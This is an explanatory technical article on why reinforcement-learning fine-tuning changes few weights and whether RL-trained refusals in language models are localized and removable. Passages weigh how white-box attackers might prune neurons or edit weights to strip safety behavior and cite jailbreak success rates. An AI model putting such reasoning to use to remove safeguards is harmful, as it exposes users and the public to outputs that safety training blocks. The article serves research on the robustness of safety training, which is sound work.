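# Sparse weight updates in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and whether RL-trained safety is localized and removable

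## Fine-tuning, weight updates and three meanings of "localized"

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, solves mathematics problems and declines dangerous requests. They mainly use two families of methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

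SFT usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, while RL changes only about 5 to 30 percent of them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). This matters for safety because developers often use RL to teach models to refuse harmful requests. If RL changes so few weights, the refusals may be localized in a small part of the network, and someone may be able to remove that part. Whether this follows depends on what "localized" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

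### Weights, checkpoints and updates

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its weights, usually billions of numbers arranged in matrices, determine those probabilities. The model turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. In the usual notation, $\theta$ is all the weights together, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Since an answer is a string of tokens, this is a product of next-token probabilities.

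At each step of training, the program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower a quantity called the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. The weight update of a training stage is the checkpoint after it minus the checkpoint before it. For a single matrix, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) writes this as $\Delta = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$. The update is a net difference, so a weight that rose for a thousand steps and then returned to its starting value contributes nothing to it.

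### Where the answers come from, and what signal they carry

SFT uses a fixed set of prompts with answers written by people or other models. The model being trained generates no text during this process. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same next-token loss as the original training on raw text, except that it normally skips the prompt tokens. The training signal is therefore very detailed, with one correct token at every position in the answer.

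In RL, the model that produces the answers is called the policy, and training is on-policy when those answers come from the model being trained. The model samples several answers to each prompt, and a separate scorer rates each one, usually with a single number for the whole answer. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a piece of code.

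Side by side, the SFT loss and the policy-gradient loss, the basic loss of RL fine-tuning, look like this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_i\mid x_i) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The SFT loss averages over the $N$ examples in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, where each prompt $x_i$ comes with an example answer $y^{*}_i$. In the policy-gradient loss, the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ also stands for an average, but only the prompts come from a dataset, and the answers $y$ come from the model itself. (The sampled answers and the factor $A$ count as fixed when the program works out the direction of each step.)

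The factor $A$, called the advantage, measures how much better an answer scored than a baseline. One common baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of $1 - 0 = 1$, and each wrong one has $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The step raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. If all four are correct, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores for that prompt don't change the weights.

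So the formulas differ in who writes the answers and what multiplies the logarithm. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, list SFT as a policy gradient whose advantage is always 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT the same way, as an "off-policy" method in which a teacher supplies the answers.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, push the comparison one step further. They rewrite the direction of the SFT step as if the model had sampled the answers itself:

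$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The numerator is a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly and 0 for anything else. The denominator corrects for rarity. If the model would write the example answer once in a million tries, the formula multiplies that one success by a million, so the example counts in full however unlikely the model was to write it. RL has no such correction. An answer that rare will almost never appear among the samples, and it has almost no influence on the weights.

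The loss and the source of the answers can be varied separately. In rejection sampling, for example, the model writes many answers, a scorer keeps the best, and the model then trains on those with the ordinary SFT loss, so this is SFT on on-policy data. Simply comparing SFT with RL changes both at once, so it can't show which one matters.

Preference optimization belongs to neither family cleanly. Its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses a dataset in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. It compares the model in training with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of a model, usually the one that training started from. Write $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which an answer's log-probability now exceeds its value in the frozen copy. The loss is then

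$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_c) - s(y_r))\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the dataset, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the result stays tied to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The signal is a comparison, as in RLHF, but in standard DPO the answers are fixed before training begins, as in SFT.

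Writers use "RL" and "on-policy" in different ways, which affects how to read the numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and two related methods, KTO and SimPO, as RL algorithms, so some of the models behind their 5 to 30 percent figure sampled no answers during the training stage being measured. Lambert notes that "on-policy" in RL proper means data from the current version of the model, whereas writers on preference tuning also use it for answers from the checkpoint at which the stage began.

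### KL divergence, LoRA and safety training

A weight update describes the inside of a model. For the outside, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution over answers is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant reply. The model gives each with probability 0.5 before training and refuses with probability 0.9 afterwards. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence between identical distributions is zero.

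Many RL runs subtract a KL penalty from the reward to hold the model near its starting point. Lambert derives the ideal policy that such a run moves toward: $\pi_{\star}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. This policy reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer that began with zero probability would stay at zero. If a refusal earns one point more than compliance and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which takes a 50 percent refusal rate to 88 percent. SFT minimizes the divergence of the data from the model, while RL with a penalty minimizes the divergence of the model from the ideal policy.

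Neither KL divergence nor the number of changed weights determines the other. For example, where one matrix directly follows another, doubling every number in the first and halving every number in the second changes all of these weights but leaves the outputs the same.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a less resource-intensive way to fine-tune. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses LoRA in this usual way to train refusals into a model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even so, folding $BA$ into $W$ changes practically every entry of $W$.

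Safety training is training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them well. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) describe RLHF as one of the main tools for this and DPO as a simpler substitute. For safety training, each DPO example contains a harmful request, a chosen answer that declines, and a rejected answer that complies.

### Sparse is not the same as low-rank

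Update sparsity is the share of weights that a training stage left alone. For a model with $n$ weights, $\theta^{0}$ before the stage and $\theta^{1}$ after it, Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^{0},\theta^{1}) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^{1}-\theta^{0}\rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. They treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$, an allowance for the limited precision of bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which their models store weights.

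Update sparsity is the share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Even when it is high, the model's weights may all be non-zero and in use. It also ignores the size of each change, so a weight that barely moved counts as much as one that doubled. The number of changed weights can still be large, since a sparsity of 80 percent in a model of 7 billion weights means that 1.4 billion changed.

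It also says nothing about rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix changed. Here are two possible updates to a 4-by-4 matrix:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0&0&0\\ 0&0.1&0&0\\ 0&0&0.1&0\\ 0&0&0&0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\ 0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Update $D$ changes only the 4 diagonal entries out of 16, so its sparsity is 75 percent. Its rank is 4, the highest possible. Update $E$ adds the same number to all 16 entries, so its sparsity is zero, and its rank is 1.

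Applying the matrices to an input $(v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4)$ shows the practical effect of rank. $D$ adds a tenth of the input to the output, so it changes the output for every nonzero input. $E$ adds the same number, $0.1\,(v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4)$, in all four places, so it can change the output only along one line, and it has no effect on inputs whose entries sum to zero, such as $(1,-1,0,0)$. $D$ therefore affects more inputs, and in more directions, even though it changes fewer entries. LoRA at rank 1 can produce $E$ exactly but can't produce $D$. Anyone who takes "RL changes few weights" to mean a narrow change to the model's behavior is probably thinking of low rank.

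### From few changed weights to removable safety

The worry about RL-trained safety is an argument in three steps.

1. RL changes few of a model's weights.
2. So the behavior that RL trained depends on few weights.
3. So safety behavior that comes from RL is easier to remove than its broad effects on the model's answers suggest.

The steps of this argument come from separate lines of work. Step 1 is the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, presents the conclusion of step 2, applied to safety, as the hypothesis behind a whole line of research, namely that identifiable subsets of the parameters carry safety behavior. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reason from there toward step 3. They argue that if safety depends on a small subset of neurons, it has a structural weakness, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download.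 But the research on safety neurons looks for parts that a finished model needs, and doesn't start from a count of the weights that training changed. The argument therefore moves from few weights *changing* in step 1 to few weights *mattering* in step 2, and it needs a reason to think these are the same weights.

Each step concerns a different property. Update sparsity is a property of a pair of checkpoints, and anyone who has both can compute it by subtracting one from the other, without running the model. Comparisons of published models can therefore test whether step 1 is accurate as a description. They are poor evidence about what causes the sparsity, because published models differ in data, learning rate and length of training all at once. Testing whether RL itself produces the sparsity requires controlled training runs that vary one of these factors at a time.

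Functional localization is the degree to which one behavior in one model depends on a small, identifiable set of weights or neurons (a neuron is one of the intermediate values a layer computes, together with the weights that feed it). Researchers can test for it by setting the weights of some neurons to zero, returning some of the updated weights to their earlier values, or restricting training to a chosen set, and then checking whether the behavior survives. They also need to test a random set of the same size as a control. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones can't reveal functional localization. Nor can returning *all* the updated weights to their earlier values, because that restores the old checkpoint whether the update was sparse or dense.

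An update can be sparse without any such localization. For example, a network of 1,000 weights might add up a refusal score and refuse whenever the score exceeds 5. On a harmful prompt, the score starts at 0. Training changes 100 of the weights, and each change adds 0.1, which raises the score to 10. Update sparsity is 90 percent, but undoing any ten of the changes only lowers the score to 9, so the model still refuses. Stopping the refusal requires undoing fifty. Refusal also depends on many weights that RL didn't change if the model could already recognize harmful requests before RL and RL only linked that recognition to refusal.

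Removability is how easily someone can eliminate the behavior while keeping the model's other abilities intact, so it can be measured only once we specify what that person can do. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read the output, from white-box attackers, who hold the weights and can edit them. Further training is another way to remove the behavior. Their defense targets attackers who prune neurons or tamper with internal signals, and they exclude attackers who fine-tune the model from its scope.

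A behavior can be localized and still hard to remove in this sense. Suppose refusals depend on twenty neurons that the model also needs to work out what a user is asking for. Zeroing those neurons would stop the refusals, but the model would also stop giving useful answers, which are most of what an attacker wanted from it.

Researchers studying how models store facts have long inferred where to control a behavior from where it is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) calls finding the components responsible for a behavior "localization" and changing components in order to change behavior "editing". It argues that a successful edit at the suggested place does not by itself show that the place was necessary or the best choice, and that the same change might be possible elsewhere in the network. In the case of safety, knocking out a few neurons may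 remove refusals even though the refusals also depend on much else. A behavior that is spread over every layer may also vanish after a short round of further training that changes all the weights slightly.

Step 3 could therefore be true even if step 2 is false, and it needs its own evidence. The direct test is to train two copies of one model for safety, one by RL and the other by SFT, until both refuse equally well, then attack both with the same access and effort and record what happens to their other abilities. Testing the last words of step 3 also requires measuring how broadly the safety training changed the model's answers, which has to be done from the outputs.

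## Comparisons of published models: how many weights RL changes

Many developers publish a model's weights both before and after a training stage. Mukherjee and colleagues took the checkpoints for their count from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### Ten pairs of checkpoints

Most of these models went through pretraining on raw text, then SFT, then RL or preference optimization. For the last stage, Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of checkpoints covering seven algorithms. In four pairs, the model sampled its own answers during training. Two of these used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which uses the average score for a prompt as its baseline. One used PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the baseline, and one used PRIME, which also scores the steps within an answer. The other six pairs used preference optimization with DPO,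 KTO, SimPO or ORPO.

The table gives the percentage of weights that stayed the same. The third column uses the standard tolerance of 0.00001. The last column, taken from an appendix, uses a tolerance a thousand times smaller. A dash means the appendix has no figure.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged (%), standard tolerance | Unchanged (%), strict tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
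| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 | – |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | 81.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta 7B | ORPO | 76.9 | 73.2 |

(The main table and the appendix attach the SimPO figure of 86.5 to two different Llama 3 models. The strict figure here belongs to the one in the appendix.)

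At the standard tolerance, between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the SFT stage for three of the models in the table, the two Tulu 3 models and Eurus-2. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent of their weights unchanged. The next stage changed a fifth or less of the weights in the same Tulu models and just under a quarter in Eurus-2.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from the pretrained model, without SFT, for more than 8,000 steps, and 86 percent of its weights had the same values afterward. This is evidence against the idea that RL updates look sparse only because SFT has already made most of the changes.

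The two models whose weights changed least, Eurus with KTO and the 70B Tulu with DPO, were trained with preference optimization. The four models that sampled their own answers changed in 14 to 32 percent of their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also report preference-optimized models well outside their headline range of 5 to 30 percent. Training changed 46.8 percent of the weights in Mistral-ORPO-alpha and about 93 percent in Zephyr-7B-Beta, which was trained with DPO but had updates as dense as those from SFT. They attribute the Zephyr result to training on answers that were unlike the model's own.

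All these figures are net differences between the weights before and after training. For PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues also tracked the training run across 21 intermediate checkpoints. About 72 percent of the weights never changed, 20 percent ended up different, and the remaining 8 percent changed but returned to their original values.

### What counts as an unchanged weight

The large drops in the last column of the table come from the way bfloat16 stores numbers. The format keeps only eight binary digits of precision, so the gap between neighboring storable values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, so even a one-step change exceeds the tolerance of 0.00001 and the weight counts as changed. Near 0.001 the gap is only about 0.000008, so a weight that moves by one step counts as unchanged even though its stored value is different.

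Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize the fixed tolerance on these grounds in *The Path Not Taken*. In their example, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still counts as unchanged. They also warn of the opposite error, in which two values count as different even though bfloat16 would round them to the same number. That can't happen when both checkpoints are already in bfloat16, so for such published models any error from the fixed tolerance should overstate sparsity.

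The looser tolerance overstates sparsity by amounts that vary a lot between models. At the strict tolerance, the share of unchanged weights falls from 96.0 to 71.8 percent for the KTO model and from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for the PPO model, but hardly moves for DeepSeekMath. Across the twelve models in the appendix, the share of changed weights at the strict tolerance ranges from 12 to 50 percent.

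Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. If $w$ is the old value and $\hat{w}$ the new one, they count a weight as unchanged when

$$|\hat{w} - w| \;\le\; 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39 percent of the larger one, so a threshold of 0.1 percent counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. This test was applied to fifteen pairs of mostly recent checkpoints, twelve from RL with verifiable rewards and three from SFT. RL left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for SFT.

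Two of their models also appear in a table in *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which kept the fixed tolerance. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, 77.4 percent of weights count as unchanged under the fixed tolerance and 53.8 percent under the relative test. For DeepCoder-1.5B, a programming model, the figures are 70.3 and 45.5 percent. Switching from the fixed tolerance to the relative test therefore roughly doubles the share of weights counted as changed.

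Other plausible rules give more extreme results. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on RL fine-tuning, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. In a model with 14 billion weights, no weight met this threshold after 200 steps of full RL fine-tuning. Verma concludes that the update consists of tiny shifts spread across the model, with no distinct subnetwork. The threshold is awkward, though, because for a typical weight it lies just above the smallest change bfloat16 can record, which is about 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the weight's value. The result does show that the individual changes are very small.

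Training programs often keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which can record much smaller changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared these copies before and after single updates in a GRPO run and found that only 0.54 percent of the weights stayed the same. The measured share of weights that RL changes can therefore range from none to nearly all, depending on the method. For comparing published models, the bitwise test is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on a chosen cutoff. It still shows a contrast between RL and SFT, but it doesn't support the "5 to 30 percent" figure.

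### Where the RL and SFT ranges meet

The closest thing to a matched comparison in Zhu and colleagues' data is a pair of models called UniReason. Both started from the same 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model and were trained on mathematics problems. Training left 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged in the SFT version and 68.3 percent in the RL version.

The results are less consistent in the larger set of SFT models that Wu and colleagues collected. Their table has six SFT models and seven RL models. Five of the SFT models left between 2 and 22 percent of their weights unchanged, and six of the RL models left between 70 and 86 percent unchanged. The two exceptions are MiniMath, an SFT model that left 60.4 percent unchanged, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, an RL model that left 46.5 percent unchanged, so in this pair the SFT model changed a smaller share of its weights. A bitwise count might narrow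 or reverse this gap, since the fixed tolerance overstates the unchanged share more for some models than for others. But as they stand, the figures don't support the statement by Wu and colleagues that RL models have fewer updated parameters whichever algorithm trained them.

The share of weights that RL changes also varies widely between models, even when they share a starting point. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined three agents, or models trained to carry out tasks in several steps, that all began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the fixed tolerance, RL had changed 3.2 percent of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2 percent in the agent that uses software tools, and 54.3 percent in the one that handles long documents. The coding agent's update is sparser than that of any model in the original table.

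RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, but whether a model was trained with RL is a poor predictor of how many of its weights changed, and vice versa.

### The changes are in nearly every matrix

Mukherjee and colleagues found about the same share of changed weights in almost every layer and weight matrix of a DPO model and a PRIME model. The main exception was the layer-normalization weights, a very small group that rescales the signals passing through the network, which hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found similarly even changes across the middle layers of their RL models. The input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into tokens, changed little in these models, but the output layer changed a good deal in the SFT models.

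A sparse update isn't necessarily localized in the ordinary sense of being confined to a particular place, such as a layer or a group of neurons. Changing a fifth of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix changes about 3.4 million of them, or an average of 819 per row. If each row feeds one neuron and the changes are spread evenly, every neuron in that layer has hundreds of changed input weights, even though most of the layer's weights stay the same. If other layers are similar, an attacker who switches off neurons couldn't disable this "subnetwork" without switching off the whole model.

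The updates also have nearly full rank. In four models, trained with DPO, PRIME, KTO and GRPO, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices averaged 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank. This is not very remarkable, because even a very sparse update can have full rank. As in the earlier 4-by-4 example, changing only the diagonal (0.02 percent of the entries in the matrix above) would be enough, and millions of scattered changes almost always will be too. Every direction also counts equally toward plain rank, however small the change along it.

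A later paper, *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter measure. It breaks each update into its independent directions and counts how many, starting with the strongest, are needed to cover 99 percent of the sum of their squared strengths. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics, using GRPO and AdamW, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps). About 91 percent of the weights stayed the same, but reaching the 99 percent threshold took about 88 percent of the available directions. A large square matrix of random noise would need about 77 percent, and an oblong one more, so by this measure these updates are spread over their directions about as evenly as noise.

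An update can have full rank while most of its directions add little to the skill under test. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the strongest direction of an update and scales it up to the size of the full update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the model in such experiments reasons almost as well as the fully trained one.

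### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If RL changes a particular part of the network that a behavior depends on, separate training runs should change the same part. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by measuring, for pairs of runs, what share of the weights changed in one had also changed in the other. They measured this in both directions because the two runs may change different numbers of weights.

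If run B changed 36.7 percent of all weights, it should by chance also have changed about 36.7 percent of any set of weights chosen independently of run B. The table gives these chance levels in parentheses.

| What differed between the runs | Share of A's changes also in B (%) | Share of B's changes also in A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5 (36.7) | 60.6 (36.7) |
| Training data | 26.7 (14.6) | 67.1 (36.7) |
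| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1 (23.0) | 33.2 (12.9) |

The runs in the first two rows start from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B. The last row compares a new DPO run with the published PRIME model, both starting from the same SFT model.

The overlap is between 1.6 and 2.6 times what chance would give, so the changes don't fall at random. But in the first row, where the two runs differ only in their random seed, about four in ten of the weights changed in one run were not changed in the other. If both runs learned the same behavior, as one would expect, many of the changes in each run were not needed for it.

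Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five published RL models. All five start from the same distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, but they differ in training data and in details of the RL method. Zhu and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between pairs of models, which is the number of weights that changed in both models divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the thirteenth layer, the overlap averages 0.58 for the query matrices (one of the sets of weights that control attention), compared with 0.43 by chance. For the other matrices in that layer, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance.

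On the table's scale, two equally large sets with a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 share 73 percent of their members, and two with an overlap of 0.43 share 60 percent. The margin over chance is smaller than in the runs of Mukherjee and colleagues because the models compared here changed so many weights that much of the overlap was unavoidable.

Zhu and colleagues also mapped where the shared changes occur and found that they form stripes. In some attention matrices, whole rows changed more than their neighbors, and in others, whole columns did. In a training run of their own, the stripes were visible by step 240 and remained at step 1,200. They found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models. They conclude that the pretrained model largely determines where the visible changes occur, whatever the data or the RL method.

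If that is right, it counts against treating the updated subnetwork as the location of the trained behavior. When a mathematics run and a programming run update the same weights, the location of those updates doesn't identify either skill. Part of the overlap may also come from a rounding effect that neither chance level accounts for. In bfloat16, a small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, and runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights.

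Yuan and colleagues' three agents, trained for different jobs, also changed more of the same weights than chance predicts, though only slightly more for the two with denser updates. Of the weights that changed in the coding agent, only 6.3 percent stayed the same in both other agents, compared with about 25 percent if each agent had changed its weights at random. For the tool and long-document agents, the figures are 40.8 and 47.5 percent, compared with about 44 and 52 percent by chance. Models can change the same weights in different ways, however, and Wu and colleagues found the updates of separate RL models to be nearly orthogonal.

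### Measurements of safety-trained models

The RL models in these counts learned mathematics, programming, tool use or general preferences. General preference data may include some refusals, but none of the counts isolates a stage of safety training. The closest measurements of safety training cover the size of the weight changes rather than the number of weights changed.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers). They used SFT on refusals in some runs and DPO in others, and found that DPO changed the weights less. DPO also improved safety less in some of the models. When they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on safety data alone, SFT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 40 percent to almost zero, while DPO cut it only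 to 16 percent. DPO may therefore have changed the weights less partly because the models learned less from it. Neither method had the model sample its own answers during training, so the comparison can't show how RL proper changes the weights.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes its weight changes as highly localized. The method trains a model to judge whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, using signals from a small added classifier. For each matrix, the paper divides the size of the change by the size of the original weights. This ratio was larger in the layers near the output and relatively small in the matrices that pass each layer's result back to the rest of the network.

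This is consistent with the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues found, since the same share of weights can change in every layer while the changes in some layers are much bigger. The two results also come from different kinds of training, since the classifier method isn't RL.

The claim that safety training by RL changes few weights is so far an extrapolation from other tasks. That extrapolation is shaky because the share of weights changed ranged from 3 to 54 percent across three tasks trained from the same starting model.

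### What else differs between published models

According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the main control on sparsity is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. RL usually runs at lower learning rates than SFT because larger steps make it unstable. Comparisons of typical published RL and SFT models therefore also compare small steps with large ones. This is difficult to correct for afterwards because developers don't always publish their exact training settings, as Mukherjee and colleagues note.

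Differences in training length and data also make the models hard to compare. The two RL models with the most changed weights in Zhu and colleagues' table are versions of ProRL, a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training left 38.4 and 36.3 percent of their weights unchanged, compared with 53.8 percent for DeepScaleR, which started from the same model but was trained only on mathematics. The difference could come from the longer training, the broader data, or both. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for longer still, and 86 percent of its weights stayed unchanged, but it is a much larger model and its figure uses the looser tolerance.

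Even a perfectly matched count of changed weights wouldn't show what those weights do. Wu and colleagues tracked two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, across checkpoints from PPO training. The number of changed weights grew during training, while accuracy rose and fell. Since the count didn't follow accuracy, we can hardly use it to identify which weights the models' performance depends on.

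## Controlled training runs: what makes the updates sparse

Several groups have run controlled training experiments to find out why RL leaves so many stored weights unchanged. They varied the training data, the KL penalty, the learning rate, the number format and the optimizer, and they disagree about the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the data, while others attribute it to rounding or to the structure of the pretrained model.

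The cause of the sparsity affects what it could mean for safety. If most weights receive no gradient at all, the weights that change are in effect the ones RL needs to change. If nearly every weight receives a gradient but the number format rounds away small changes, which weights change depends partly on the rounding.

### Training on the model's own answers

The data explanation is based on the size of the gradient. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a token in a training answer, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. This is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. A model's own answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so training on those answers should require only small changes to the weights.

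SFT normally uses outside answers and RL normally uses the model's own, so Mukherjee and colleagues looked for exceptions. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with filtered answers that the model had written itself. This left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged, more than in most of the RL models they had counted. RAFT++, a published model trained by repeating the sampling and filtering over several rounds, had 69.4 percent unchanged. In the reverse case, Zephyr-7B-Beta was trained with DPO on unfamiliar answers and had a dense update. The choice of loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether an update is sparse.

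The KL penalty made almost no difference to sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. They also ruled out gradient clipping, which caps the size of each step, as a main cause. As training went on in their PRIME run, the unchanged share fell slowly and then leveled off at around 80 percent.

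These comparisons suggest that the data contributes to sparsity, but they don't separate its effect from those of other training differences. RAFT++ and Zephyr come from other teams, and the paper gives no learning rates for the comparison. Small steps or a short run could explain part of the 91.2 percent sparsity in the filtered-answer run.

The explanation from gradient size also has a gap. Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which update a weight $\theta$ roughly as follows:

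$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ both shrink tenfold and the step stays about the same. So with Adam, small gradients don't automatically produce small steps. If the model's own answers lead to smaller changes, there must be another reason, for instance that their gradients keep changing direction.

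### How bfloat16 hides a small change

A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 0.015625 and 0.03125, the values are therefore about 0.00012 apart.

Bfloat16 stores a weight of 0.02 as 0.0200195, and the next value it can store is 0.0201416. A new value rounds up only if it passes the midpoint between them, so the weight has to grow by more than 0.000061 before its stored value changes.

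Now suppose the learning rate is 0.000003, a typical value for RL, and each step raises the weight by that amount. Most training programs add the steps to a 32-bit master copy and round this copy to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. After one step, the master copy has grown by 0.000003 and still rounds to the old value. After 20 steps, it has grown by 0.00006, just short of the midpoint. On the 21st step it passes the midpoint, and the bfloat16 value jumps by 0.00012. Without a master copy, the program would add each step directly to the bfloat16 value. Each result would round back to the old value, so the weight would never change.

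For a weight near 0.0005, neighboring bfloat16 values are only 0.0000038 apart, so one step of 0.000003 is enough to round it to the next value, even though rounding would erase the same step in a large weight.

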